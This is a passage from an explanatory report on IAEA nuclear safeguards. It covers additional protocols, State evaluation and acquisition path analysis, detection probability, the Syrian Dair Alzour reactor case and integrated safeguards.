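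The export reports cover only equipment and materials on the protocol's list. The list leaves out many goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as certain machine tools and high-strength metals, which a secret programme would also need. The reports also cannot show equipment that a country makes for itself or buys from smugglers.

### How often inspectors use these powers

In 2018 the Agency carried out 183 complementary accesses, up from 140 the year before. That was about one for every twelve of its 2,195 inspections, and an average of fewer than one and a half for each of the 135 States applying a protocol. The Agency had 276 inspectors at the end of that year. They reported restrictions on access to locations, material or records in a number of States, and trouble getting equipment through customs in some of those States.

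The imbalance is partly deliberate. Inspectors must return to a plutonium store repeatedly because a State could divert the material at any time, whereas they need complementary access only for spot checks and open questions. Even so, the figures show that inspectors are unlikely to visit a secret workshop away from any nuclear site by chance. They will go there only if an image, a shipment, a sample or a tip gives them a reason.

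For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives totals from a video that the Agency showed in Vienna:

- nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, in 191 States;
- nearly 1,000 samples;
- more than 2,800 commercial satellite images;
- nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in operation;
- more than 24,000 seals checked.

These totals combine complementary access with other visits. In 2018, inspections, complementary accesses and checks of plant designs totaled 3,011, so the amount of fieldwork seems to have changed little in seven years.

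### States that refuse the protocol

At the end of 2025, 144 States had an additional protocol in force, and the EU reported that Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. Another twelve States had signed one by the end of 2025 but not brought it into force, including Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia, which signed in 2005. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) records that Iran, also among the twelve, applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016 but has not done so since February 2021. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela had not signed one.

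Most States without a protocol have little or no nuclear industry. Argentina and Brazil are the main exceptions, since both run power reactors and have enriched uranium. The Agency estimated that the two countries accounted for almost two-thirds of what it spent in 2018 on the 45 States that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol.

States without an additional protocol are in a sound legal position. The non-proliferation treaty requires a safeguards agreement but does not mention the protocol, which came almost thirty years later. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), writing for the US Congress, describe the protocol as something States "could conclude voluntarily". The EU told the Board in June 2026 that a safeguards agreement and a protocol together are "the current verification standard", and that protocols are "indispensable" if the Agency is to give assurance about undeclared activity.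 This is a strong argument that the Agency needs the protocol, but it does not oblige States to accept one, and the EU itself only called on the remaining States to join.

Brazil also objects that the bargain is unfair. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out any addition to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon States had made progress on their own disarmament. The protocol does let each nuclear-weapon State choose the measures it considers useful and consistent with its treaty obligations, while States with comprehensive agreements must accept every measure. Supporters reply that inspectors cannot usefully search for a secret weapons programme in a country that openly has one, and that a country's neighbours benefit from the checks at least as much as the nuclear powers do. This is a fair answer about verification, but it doesn't address Brazil's complaint about disarmament.

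Secrecy is a more practical worry. Brazil developed its own centrifuges, and in 2004 it argued with the Agency over screens that hid them from inspectors at its Resende plant before the two sides compromised. It is also working on a nuclear-powered submarine. Managed access is meant for this kind of problem, and the protocol requires the Agency to protect what its inspectors learn. But a government that fears losing a design may still prefer to avoid the visit, particularly since it could not be sure of winning a dispute over what to cover.

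Since the early 1990s Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear material, an arrangement few other countries have. They do this through a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which works alongside the IAEA. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, agreed that its members could for the time being accept a regional arrangement of this kind instead of an additional protocol when considering sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology.

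Two neighbours and former rivals probably watch each other closely, and each would have good reason to report a hidden plant across the border. But the joint agency mainly accounts for declared material, and it does not give the IAEA the wider declarations or access that a protocol would. If the IAEA became suspicious of a building away from the declared plants in either country, it would have to ask for a voluntary visit or call for a special inspection.

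## How the evaluation of a State becomes a finding

Accounting reports, protocol declarations, swipe results and satellite images reach the Agency separately, and none of them alone can show whether a State has hidden anything. So staff in Vienna have to judge whether they are consistent with one another. The Agency calls this work State evaluation, and its staff wrote the first State evaluation report in 1995. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the process. The Secretariat wrote it after several member States complained that they had no clear description of how the Secretariat planned safeguards for a whole country.

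### From the evaluation group to the Board

The Agency's Department of Safeguards has a State evaluation group for every State with a safeguards agreement in force. A country officer leads each group, and the other members are staff who know the State's type of nuclear industry. The group plans the year's checks and evaluates the results. This lets the evidence inform the planning, but it also means that the people who choose what to check later help decide whether the checks were thorough enough.

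The group uses the State's reports, the findings of inspectors and laboratories, and other sources such as scientific papers, patents, trade data and other governments. Most of the information comes from the State's reports and the IAEA's own checks. In 2014 the IAEA said it received around 700,000 entries in accounting reports and 2,100 declarations under additional protocols each year, but only about 150 reports of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that suppliers had turned down.

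Specialists check each item before the group relies on it. If one plant reports a shipment, they look for a matching receipt from the recipient. They compare the declarations of countries that take part in joint research. Some radiotherapy machines have shielding made of depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, so the specialists also compare a State's reported stock of the metal with a directory of radiotherapy centres. When a swipe result does not fit the declared work, they consider whether someone mislabelled or contaminated the sample.

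The group then checks whether all the information is consistent. For example, a journal article might describe experiments with nuclear material that does not appear in the State's inventory. The Agency would ask the State to explain and, if the answer left doubts, could send inspectors to the laboratory. Other questions arise from simple arithmetic errors in reports.

The group writes up its analysis and its conclusion in a State evaluation report, which then goes through these stages:

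1. Reviewers in the group's own division read the report, and the division's director approves it.
2. A departmental committee reviews it and recommends a conclusion to the Director General. A separate section, in the office of the head of the department, checks its quality.
3. The Director General considers the recommendations and reports the conclusions for all States to the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report.
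4. The Board takes note of that report and authorises the Agency to publish the Safeguards Statement.

The Secretariat decides whether a State deserves the broader conclusion, and the Board does not vote on it. Everyone who reviews the decision before it reaches the Board works for the Agency.

### What the Agency must finish first

To draw the broader conclusion, the Agency must first satisfy itself that the State has not diverted declared material. For undeclared material and activities, the IAEA set out three further requirements in its report for 2018. It must have:

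- evaluated the State as a whole, using all the relevant information it has;
- carried out complementary access, the visits that an additional protocol allows, "as necessary";
- addressed every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency that it found along the way.

None of these requirements has a public number or a deadline. The Secretariat decides how many visits are necessary, and a country with one research laboratory will presumably need fewer than a country with an enrichment plant. The requirement to address every anomaly is probably the hardest to plan for, because nobody knows in advance how many questions will come up, and answering them depends on the State as well as the Agency. A ministry with nothing to hide can still delay the conclusion by a year if it takes that long to answer a letter.

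### Acquisition path analysis

Before an evaluation group can search a country for undeclared activity, it needs to know what a secret programme there might look like.

The evaluation starts from three generic objectives, which are the same for every State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared places, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the State. These objectives correspond to the three findings in the Safeguards Statement. The group carries out an acquisition path analysis to turn them into technical objectives that inspectors can work on.

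In this analysis, the group lists the technically plausible ways the State could obtain material fit for a nuclear weapon and breaks each one into steps. It then sets a technical objective for detecting each step. The analysis covers only the material, not the work of building a weapon from it, and makes no assumption about whether the government wants a weapon.

The IAEA gives the example of a State with two declared plants, a research reactor and a conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. The State could secretly make plutonium by placing pieces of uranium, called targets, in the reactor, where some of the uranium would absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium. Hibbs and colleagues go through the same example and suggest checks for each step:

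| Step | Where it happens | Generic objective it falls under | Checks that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium | Declared conversion plant | Diversion of declared material | Established methods for declared plants, such as material accounting and inspections |
| Make the uranium into targets | Hidden site | Undeclared material or activities | Environmental samples at research sites, published information about the State's research, complementary access |
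| Irradiate the targets | Declared research reactor | Undeclared production at a declared place | Established methods for declared plants, such as inspections and checks of the reactor's design |
| Reprocess the targets to extract plutonium | Hidden site | Undeclared material or activities | The same as for making targets |

Inspectors know where the conversion plant and the reactor are, and they have decades of experience checking such places. According to Hibbs and colleagues, the Agency now also sets objectives for the hidden steps. These are harder to meet, because the Agency must first work out where to look. If a research institute had published work on dissolving irradiated uranium, for example, the group might choose to visit its laboratories and take swipe samples.

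The State would have to complete all four steps without the Agency noticing, so a strong check at the reactor can partly make up for a weaker search for the target workshop. The compensation is only partial because the State might have a second, undeclared reactor, which the group would have to analyse as a separate path.

In another of the IAEA's examples, a State takes spent fuel from declared power reactors, reprocesses it in a hot cell at a declared research reactor, and turns the plutonium into metal. To detect this, the Agency would account for the fuel, inspect the reactors, and check the design and use of the hot cell. It would use published information and complementary access to look for the metalworking.

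A group cannot give every technical objective the same effort. To set priorities, it considers which steps the State is technically able to carry out, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, how well the Agency can check each step, and how many paths the check would cover. A search for secret reprocessing might deserve more effort than a check that covers only one unlikely path, because it would cover any path that ends in a hidden plutonium plant.

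This differs from how the Agency had planned since the late 1980s. Its Safeguards Criteria listed what inspectors should do at each type of plant and how often. They were based on the assumption that any State might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. The IAEA admits that they encouraged staff to complete the listed activities rather than focus on their purpose. A path analysis is more flexible, but its quality depends on how much the group knows about what the State can do. An analysis of Iraq in 1990 might well have given little weight to electromagnetic enrichment, because the Agency did not know that Iraqi engineers were working on it.

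### The six State-specific factors

The IAEA uses six factors to adapt its plan to each State. It calls the list "exhaustive", meaning that staff may not add others.

| Factor | Examples of what the Agency considers |
|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement and the Agency's current conclusion | Whether the State has the broader conclusion |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Plants, stocks, research, and the ability to build enrichment or reprocessing equipment |
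| Technical capabilities of the national or regional accounting system | Whether it carries out its own inspections and has its own measuring equipment |
| The Agency's ability to use certain measures | Whether cameras can send data to Vienna, and whether inspectors can arrive unannounced |
| Nature and scope of cooperation | Whether reports are complete and on time, and whether inspectors get visas and access |
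| The Agency's experience in the State | Unresolved anomalies, late shipment of samples, power cuts, local security |

The second factor matters most for the path analysis because it determines which paths are plausible. The others mainly affect which measures the Agency chooses and how often it uses them. For example, if a State's accounting is good, the Agency may be able to make more use of the State's own inspection data, though it keeps the right to take its own measurements.

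Most of the factors are practical matters that either side could check, such as whether a State can install a data link or whether a visa arrives on time. Cooperation also covers the Agency's behaviour, such as whether it gives the State timely notice of visits. But the same factor includes how responsive a State is to the Agency's questions, and two reasonable officials might disagree about whether a long legal reply is careful or evasive.

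### How long the first broader conclusion takes

The time between an additional protocol's entry into force and a State's first broader conclusion can vary widely. Comparing the entry-into-force dates in the IAEA's status list of additional protocols with the first year for which each State received the conclusion shows this variation.

| State | Additional protocol in force | First year covered by the broader conclusion | Approximate wait, to the end of that year |
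|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 1999 | 2003 | 4 years |
| United Arab Emirates | December 2010 | 2022 | 12 years |
| Morocco | April 2011 | 2024 | Nearly 14 years |

In *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna counts Japan's conclusions from 2004, because the Secretariat reported its conclusion for 2003 in that year. In *UAE secures IAEA's highest nuclear safeguards assurance for fourth year*, Rasheed counts the United Arab Emirates' conclusion for 2025 as the fourth in a row, so the run began with the conclusion for 2022. The IAEA reported that its conclusion for 2024 was the first for Morocco.

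The IAEA's public reports do not explain the individual delays. The size of the nuclear industry cannot be the main reason, because Japan had dozens of power reactors, as well as enrichment and reprocessing plants, and waited the shortest time. Japan also had a well-staffed accounting system and a long record of inspections, which probably made its declarations easier to check. The United Arab Emirates built its first nuclear power plant during its wait, so the evaluation group had to assess a programme that was still changing. That may have slowed the work, but it does not obviously explain a wait of twelve years. It also cannot explain Morocco's wait, because Morocco had no power plant.

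Weak administration is a likely cause in some of the other countries. The IAEA reported that in 2018 some States had still not set up the national accounting system their safeguards agreements require. An evaluation group can hardly finish its work if nobody in the State is responsible for answering its questions.

The Agency's resources may also matter. In 2014, according to the IAEA, 54 States had both agreements but were still waiting for the broader conclusion. They held about 2 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards but took up about 8 per cent of the safeguards budget. That averaged only about 0.15 per cent of the budget per State, which had to pay for ordinary inspections as well as the search for undeclared activity.

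The Agency uses the same phrase whether a State is slow to answer letters, a hard technical question is still open, or staff have not had time to review the State's file. Unless the Secretariat reports a specific concern, nobody outside the Agency can tell which of these is holding up the conclusion.

### The dispute over the State-level concept

The Agency plans and evaluates safeguards for a State as a whole, a practice it calls the State-level concept. It began working this way in the 1990s but first used the name in its report for 2004. Its plan for an individual country is called a State-level approach.

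In 2012 several member States objected to the State-level concept. Hibbs and colleagues, who do not name them, report that these States wanted a clear description of the concept and a Board discussion of it. Some feared that it could lead the Secretariat to biased and politically motivated conclusions. They were particularly worried about the State-specific factors and information from outside sources, including other governments.

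Under the Safeguards Criteria, two countries with the same type of reactor could expect much the same inspections, and either could complain if it got more. Once the Agency adapts its plan to each country, a government that receives extra visits has no simple standard to point to. It might suspect that inspectors trust it less than its neighbour, or that a rival's intelligence service has given them false information.

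In September 2012 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all the Agency's members, asked the Secretariat to report on the concept. The resulting report, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013), traced the approach to Board decisions between 1991 and 1993 that asked the Director General to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. This was a sound legal argument for looking at the whole State, but it did not address the worry about bias. Board members raised more questions in September 2013, and the Secretariat held six technical meetings with member States between January and July 2014. The supplementary document followed in August.

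The IAEA replied to concerns about political bias that the six factors are factual and exclude "political or other extraneous considerations". It added that path analysis does not consider a State's intentions, that groups work as teams and use set methods to limit any one person's bias, and that several levels of management review the result. The Agency's statute also forbids staff to take outside instructions.

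These are sensible protections, but they all operate inside the Secretariat, so a government that distrusted the Secretariat would have to take its word that they worked. The IAEA also gave few details of the set methods, so member States could not judge how well these methods prevented bias.

The IAEA said about intelligence that information from third parties is a very small part of what it uses. Staff examine this information critically and have found some of it credible and some not. If they decide to follow it up, they always begin by approaching the State concerned, which the IAEA says is enough to resolve the matter in most cases.

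The small share is less reassuring than it sounds, because one item can matter more than thousands of routine reports. A few American satellite images of North Korea helped bring about the Agency's demand for a special inspection in February 1993. The demand was reasonable because the Agency's own laboratory results had already contradicted North Korea's declaration. Such independent evidence protects against false intelligence better than limiting how much intelligence the Agency receives. If the Agency refused intelligence altogether, it might miss the sites that a State had taken most care to hide.

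The IAEA also responded to a legal worry, saying that the concept gives it no new rights, places no new duties on States, and cannot be used to obtain the information or access that only an additional protocol provides. The Agency can change how often and how thoroughly it uses its existing measures, within the limits of each agreement. It also argued that the method had proved useful, because in a number of cases evaluating all the information about a State had led it to material and activities that the State should have declared.

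The dispute ended with a General Conference resolution in September 2015. According to Hibbs and colleagues, it called on the Agency to keep strictly to the existing safeguards agreements and to consult each State when developing and carrying out its State-level approach. The critics won these concessions, but the Agency kept the State-level concept. The Agency had State-level approaches for 53 States in 2014. It reports that by the end of 2018 it had them for 130 States with comprehensive safeguards agreements, and that these held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in all States with such agreements.

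### Calls for more openness, and the new procedure

Hibbs and colleagues, writing for a joint project of Russian and American experts, accept that the Agency has internal guidance for almost every step of its work, but they think member States know too little about it. The published documents do not explain in detail how evaluation groups use their methods to avoid error and bias. They also do not explain how the Agency measures its performance in looking for undeclared activity. For declared plants, it can measure performance by the chance of detecting a diversion.

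They recommend that the Secretariat:

- keep up an open dialogue with States and issue regular progress reports;
- publish an article on how it draws conclusions and which of its units does what;
- explain how it uses and corroborates information from open sources and third parties;
- explain its performance indicators and its quality control.

Advocates of openness about the Agency's evaluation procedures argue that the procedures, unlike the information about individual States, are not especially sensitive. They expect openness to help most when the Secretariat reports a concern or cannot draw a positive conclusion, since the State affected is then likely to question how the Secretariat reached its decision. This seems right for the general method, but the case for secrecy is stronger for some of the details. A government that knew exactly how much effort the Agency gave to each possible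 path to a weapon could choose the one with the weakest checks.

In 2019 the IAEA began a project to make path analyses more consistent for States that already had the broader conclusion. It completed a new internal procedure for these States in 2024 and described it to the General Conference in August 2025. Each path now has a coverage goal, which is higher if the path is short or involves sensitive material or processes. The evaluation group sets a performance target for each step, and together the targets must meet the path's coverage goal.

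Groups also need to estimate how long each path would take. The Agency therefore defined a model hidden plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity of material, and specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a State would need to build and run one. Experts from thirteen countries, including Brazil, Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped. Two groups assessing countries with similar industries should now reach similar estimates, which leaves less room for the views of an individual country officer. The Agency also reassesses at set intervals whether a State could develop enrichment, reactors or reprocessing, so an old judgement about its abilities should not stay in the plan indefinitely.

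By the middle of 2025 the Agency had used the new procedure for 45 States. The IAEA says the results have been "consistent, well documented, and reproducible", and that for almost all of these States the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. It also explained the procedure informally to 25 members of the Board and to other interested governments. This partly meets the request made by Hibbs and colleagues, and the 2025 report is much more specific about path analysis than the supplementary document was. The report shows how the Agency sets its priorities, but it does not give the values of the coverage goals, so readers cannot tell how much checking the Agency considers enough.

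In August 2025 the Agency was still adapting the procedure for States without the broader conclusion. A State's first such conclusion can take more than a decade. The EU, which supports the State-level concept, told the Board in June 2026 that it looked forward to more information as the work continued.

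## What finding no sign of hidden activity proves

The unpublished coverage goals matter because the value of a "no indication" finding depends on how likely the search was to detect hidden activity. The Secretariat would use the same words whether the search had a 90% chance of finding a secret plant or a 10% chance, although finding nothing is very reassuring in the first case and means little in the second.

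### The argument behind the conclusion

Written out in full, the Secretariat's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. If the State were hiding nuclear material or activities, they would probably leave signs.
2. The Agency looked in enough places, and carefully enough, to notice such signs.
3. It noticed none.
4. So the State is probably not hiding anything.

People often conclude that something is absent because they have found no sign of it. Someone who finds no droppings or gnawed packets in a larder concludes that there are no mice, and is usually right if they searched thoroughly. But finding no sign can only make the conclusion probable, and how probable depends on two quantities.

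Let *p* be the probability, before any check, that the State is violating its agreement. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the checks would reveal a violation if there were one. Assume for now that a compliant State never produces a false sign. If the checks reveal nothing, the probability that the State is cheating anyway is:

*remaining probability = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

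The numerator is the chance that the State cheats and the Agency misses it. The denominator adds the chance that the State is honest, so it covers every way of getting a clean result. If 5 per cent of 1,000 States cheat, there are 50 cheats and 950 honest States. If the checks catch half the cheats, the Agency gets 975 clean results, of which 25, or about 2.6 per cent, are wrong.

| Probability of a violation before the check | After a clean result, if d = 50% | After a clean result, if d = 90% |
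|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 2.6% | about 0.5% |
| 30% | about 18% | about 4% |

These are not Agency figures. It publishes neither number for any State, and the table only shows how the two interact.

A clean result multiplies the odds of a violation by 1 − *d*, whatever the starting odds. A State that starts at 30 per cent and passes the stricter check ends at about 4 per cent, close to where the less suspect State stood before any check. Two governments can therefore read the same Safeguards Statement and reasonably disagree about a third country. The Agency can at best give them some information about *d*. It cannot settle their disagreement, because its path analysis leaves out a State's intentions, so the governments have to estimate *p* themselves.

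Honest States do produce odd results, such as contaminated swipes and clerical errors, so the example was too generous in assuming no false signs. If one honest State in five had an anomaly that nobody could explain, 760 honest States would have clean results instead of 950, and the 2.6 per cent in the example would rise only slightly, to about 3.2. But if honest States raised unexplained signs as often as cheats did, a clean result would carry no information, so the Agency has good reason to work through every anomaly before it draws a conclusion.

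A long run of broader conclusions is better evidence than a single one, but not by as much as multiplying the effect over several years suggests. With *p* at 5 per cent and *d* at 50 per cent, five clean years in a row would bring the remaining probability below 0.2 per cent if each year's check were independent of the last. The checks are not independent, because if nothing led inspectors to a hidden workshop this year, probably nothing will next year either. A government can also start cheating in year four.

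### Detection goals for declared material

For declared material the Agency can calculate *d* fairly well, because inspectors know what ought to be there. In its glossary, the IAEA divides *d* into the chance that inspectors pick a defective item and the chance that their instrument then detects the defect. It plans its sampling around set levels of *d*, commonly 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) and 90 per cent (high).

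If a State has secretly emptied ten of the 100 sealed containers in a store, inspectors who check two at random have about a 19 per cent chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. The chance rises to about 53 per cent if they check seven containers and about 90 per cent if they check 20. If their instrument recognises an empty container only four times in five, checking 20 gives them about an 84 per cent chance of detecting the removal, so they miss their detection goal even though they did all the planned work.

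The IAEA acknowledges that, for this reason, the detection probability it achieves can be lower than the level it chose. In *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, researchers from the IAEA, two American national laboratories and the University of Massachusetts Lowell built a simulation to estimate the difference. They used typical inspection data, such as the number of items in a group and the accuracy of each kind of measurement, and simulated diversions ranging from zero to two significant quantities.

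In material accounting, the Agency also generally accepts about a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, in which the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has taken any. For declared material, it therefore has a figure for each input that an inspector supplies to the formula.

Outsiders used to see more of how well the Agency met its inspection goals. FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, cites older results in which inspectors fully met the goal for quantity in 93 per cent of cases and partly met it in another 2 per cent. For material that a State could use in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, they fully met the goal for timely detection at 85 per cent of facilities. In its report for 2000, the Secretariat analysed case by case why it had missed its goals, without naming the plants or countries. FDD found less of this analysis in the reports for 2010 and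 2015. It attributes the change partly to the Agency moving away from fixed inspection criteria, which had made success easy to count.

### Why there is no such figure for hidden activity

The Agency does not publish a detection probability for undeclared activity. An inspector who checks 20 of 100 containers knows the total, but nobody has a list of the places where a State might have hidden a centrifuge hall, so inspectors have nothing to draw a sample from.

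The IAEA's glossary does suggest how to begin an estimate. For an event, rather than a stored item, the chance of looking in time depends on how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts. Suppose a forbidden experiment at a declared laboratory leaves traces for three months, and inspectors come once a year on a random date. They have about a one in four chance of arriving in time. If they would recognise the traces 80 per cent of the time, *d* is about 20 per cent. If the Agency does not know about the laboratory, inspectors also need a reason to go there. If they have one only a quarter of the time, *d* falls to 5 per cent.

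All of these inputs are invented, and the real ones would differ greatly from one activity to another:

- A large building takes years to put up, so satellites will photograph it many times, but the analyst may see only a roof.
- A running reactor gives off heat, whereas an unfinished one does not.
- Small laboratory experiments, like the ones South Korea failed to declare, can be over in weeks.
- Uranium metal in a locked store need not show up on any image, shipping record or swipe that the Agency is likely to have.

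The claim that hidden work would leave signs is fairly safe for an industrial plant but quite weak for a storeroom. A State that wants a bomb has to go beyond work that fits in a storeroom, and each further step gives the Agency another chance to detect it. Three independent checks, each with a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, would together catch about 66 per cent of violations. But the checks may well not be independent, because a government that makes its own equipment to avoid leaving trade records will probably have thought about how to evade satellite imagery and swipe sampling too.

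The chance of detection also depends on the route a State chooses. If an acquisition path runs through a declared reactor where the Agency has a 90 per cent chance of noticing misuse, the chance of detection along the whole path is at least 90 per cent. A path that avoids declared plants faces only the weaker checks. A government that decides to cheat has an obvious reason to prefer such a path, so the average detection probability across all paths is likely to overstate the Agency's chances of catching a real violator.

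The more a government fears discovery, the less likely it is to attempt hidden nuclear work, so a high *d* should also lower *p*. The IAEA counts on this deterrence but describes it as "essentially non-quantifiable", and a government that never started a weapons programme has little reason to explain why it didn't.

The Agency has tried to quantify its search for hidden activity. It can express the target for a step on a path as a required detection probability, for example for the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The procedure it completed in 2024 extends this planning to whole paths, including the undeclared steps, and includes coverage goals and standard times for a model hidden plant. The times are useful because a plant that must run for two years gives inspectors more chances to detect it than one that needs two months.

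The Agency cannot easily test whether such targets are realistic. It can try out an instrument on dummy containers and count the mistakes, but it cannot build a few dozen secret enrichment plants to see how many its analysts find. The known cases are few, and they leave out any plant that nobody has discovered, so a success rate calculated from them would be too high. That is probably why the published simulation deals with groups of declared items, where the researchers could use real inspection data. An estimate for hidden sites would depend mostly on expert judgement, and one made in 1990 by an expert who didn't know about Iraq's electromagnetic programme would have been badly wrong.

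### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied any undeclared nuclear work, obstructed the Agency's investigation and cleared the site, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011.

By 2018 Syria had not answered the Director General's calls to cooperate. In its report for that year, the IAEA judged that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor, but still drew its usual conclusion about Syria's declared material.

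The two judgements are compatible. Syria had never declared the reactor's uranium, so a check of its declared material could not have found that uranium missing. Similarly, an accountant can confirm that every account on a company's books balances while strongly suspecting that the owner keeps another account elsewhere.

The Agency's presentation of this is easier to criticise. In the same report, it wrote that any sign of undeclared activity in a State without an additional protocol, such as Syria, "would need to be reflected in the Safeguards Statement". Yet the Statement for 2018 does not name Syria, and covers it only as one of 45 States in a paragraph about declared material. The passage on Dair Alzour, where the Agency suspected Syria of building a secret reactor, comes in the background section that follows. The Secretariat asked the Board to release both parts, so it was not hiding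 anything, but anyone who read only the Statement would not have learned of the suspicion.

A reactor needs fuel, and outsiders had wondered about Syria's for years. A January 2013 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research institute, already discussed what rules would apply if Syria exported some 50 tonnes of uranium metal. It expressed doubt that the removal of an orchard near Marj as-Sultan, reported by the *Financial Times*, proved much, but certainty that Syria would not have declared any such metal.

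In 2024 inspectors took environmental samples at three places connected with Dair Alzour. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that the samples from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some of a kind left by converting ore concentrate to uranium oxide.

Assad fell at the end of that year. In June 2025 the new government promised the Agency unrestricted access, and on 17 July 2026 it wrote to the Agency about a site Syria had never declared. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, went there in August and also saw a store containing large quantities of graphite linked to the reactor project, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Inspectors confirmed that Syria held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, with 55 tonnes in fuel rods and the rest in scrap and waste, according to a confidential Agency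 document cited in Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026). The Agency found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations it visited on 19 August, Al-Monitor (2026) reports.

At Dair Alzour, excavation uncovered a cooling system of the kind a reactor would need. The Agency confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor there and had made the fuel for it inside the country.

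A significant quantity of natural uranium is ten tonnes, so Syria had more than seven significant quantities in undeclared metal. Most or all of it was presumably in storage in 2018, when the Agency drew its conclusion about the declared material. Nothing inspectors have found since makes that conclusion false, because it didn't cover whether Syria had undeclared material, which is what most people would have wanted to know.

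The new details also show why ordinary inspections had almost no chance of finding the project. According to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), the Agency linked one of the three related locations to converting uranium or making fuel, and another to plans for reprocessing. Syria had therefore kept the fuel plant, the fuel store and the reactor off its declarations, and apparently meant to extract the plutonium at an undeclared place too. Inspectors could have accounted for all of Syria's declared material and learned nothing about this project. In the formula, *d* for those checks was close to zero, so a clean result barely changed the probability of a violation.

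Grossi said that the work in Syria "validates the long-standing evaluation" of the site, and he is right about the reactor. The Agency judged it correctly from limited evidence and held to that judgement for years despite Syria's denials. It was less successful at finding what Syria had hidden. The public learned of the reactor because Israel bombed it, and inspectors found the fuel almost nineteen years later because a new government told them where it was. An additional protocol would have given the Agency a better legal basis for asking to see such a store. But the Agency would still have needed a reason to name the location, and Assad's officials might have refused or stalled, as they did over Dair Alzour.

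On 9 September 2026 the Board resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. Syria has now filed the accounting reports and design information it owed. The 73 tonnes of uranium are under the Agency's seals and cameras and will stay in the country. From now on, a conclusion about Syria's declared material should also cover this uranium.

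This still falls short of a broader conclusion, which Syria cannot receive without an additional protocol. Speaking for the United Kingdom at the Board, Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, hoped that Syria would conclude one and looked forward to hearing where the material came from. The Agency's announcement that it had resolved its outstanding questions therefore did not mean that it had given a full account. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi told reporters that the reactor was "almost completed" and of a type very well suited to making material for weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

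### Credible assurance and false reassurance

In its 2014 document on the State-level concept, the IAEA wrote that it seeks to provide "credible assurance", because "it is not possible to provide absolute assurance". It has never said publicly what probability would count as credible.

Some early Safeguards Implementation Reports included a similar warning. According to Hibbs and colleagues, it said that the statement was not absolute, and that the level of assurance for a plant or a State depended on the type of agreement, how well the State and the plant operators cooperated, and the Agency's staff and equipment. The Safeguards Statement for 2018 has no such warning, though the Secretariat notes that it relied on the information available to it. The Statement now groups States by type of agreement, which covers part of the old warning, but readers can no longer tell from it that a shortage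 of inspectors, for example, might make one State's clean result weaker than another's.

Critics want a firmer basis for judging the Agency. Roberts, writing about whether safeguards can cope with a growth in nuclear power, asks how anyone would know that the system was heading for a disaster, and calls for clear and transparent standards. Roberts notes that the old goals for timely detection were at least clear, although they required effort at hundreds of low-risk facilities and the Agency lacked the resources to meet them everywhere. FDD similarly complains that the Agency is disclosing less. If the Agency uses identical words for 75 States and outsiders can't see how hard it looked in each, governments may be more reassured than the search justifies and may do less monitoring of their own.

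Defenders of the system can fairly reply that the Agency withholds the broader conclusion from nearly half of the eligible States, which suggests it does not draw that conclusion lightly. In Syria's case, it kept reporting its suspicions for years alongside the narrower conclusion. Governments can also pass on what their own intelligence services learn. Even a search that would catch only half of all violations is useful, because a clean result halves the odds that the State is cheating.

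That reply mostly clears the Agency of misleading careful readers of its reports. It does not answer Roberts, because a government still could not find out whether *d* for a particular country was nearer 20 or 90 per cent. The Agency has good reason to keep the figure for each path secret, but it could report how often it met its own targets across all States, including the targets for undeclared steps, much as it once did for declared plants.

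## Integrated safeguards: the lighter inspections that follow

Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a State, it can check the State's declared plants less often, under a combination of measures it calls integrated safeguards. The IAEA says that it developed the Conceptual Framework for Integrated Safeguards over three years with member States and outside experts, and that the framework came before the Board in March 2002. Under this framework, how closely inspectors watch a known plant depends partly on how well the IAEA has searched for unknown ones.

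### Why hidden plants affect the checks on spent fuel

To make a bomb from spent fuel, a State would have to dissolve the fuel, separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant and turn it into metal. To use low-enriched uranium, it would have to enrich it further in an enrichment plant. If the State had the necessary plant hidden and ready to run, it could turn diverted fuel into bomb material within a few months, so inspectors would need to notice the loss quickly. If it had no such plant, it would have to build one first, and inspectors who noticed the loss after ten months would probably still be in time.

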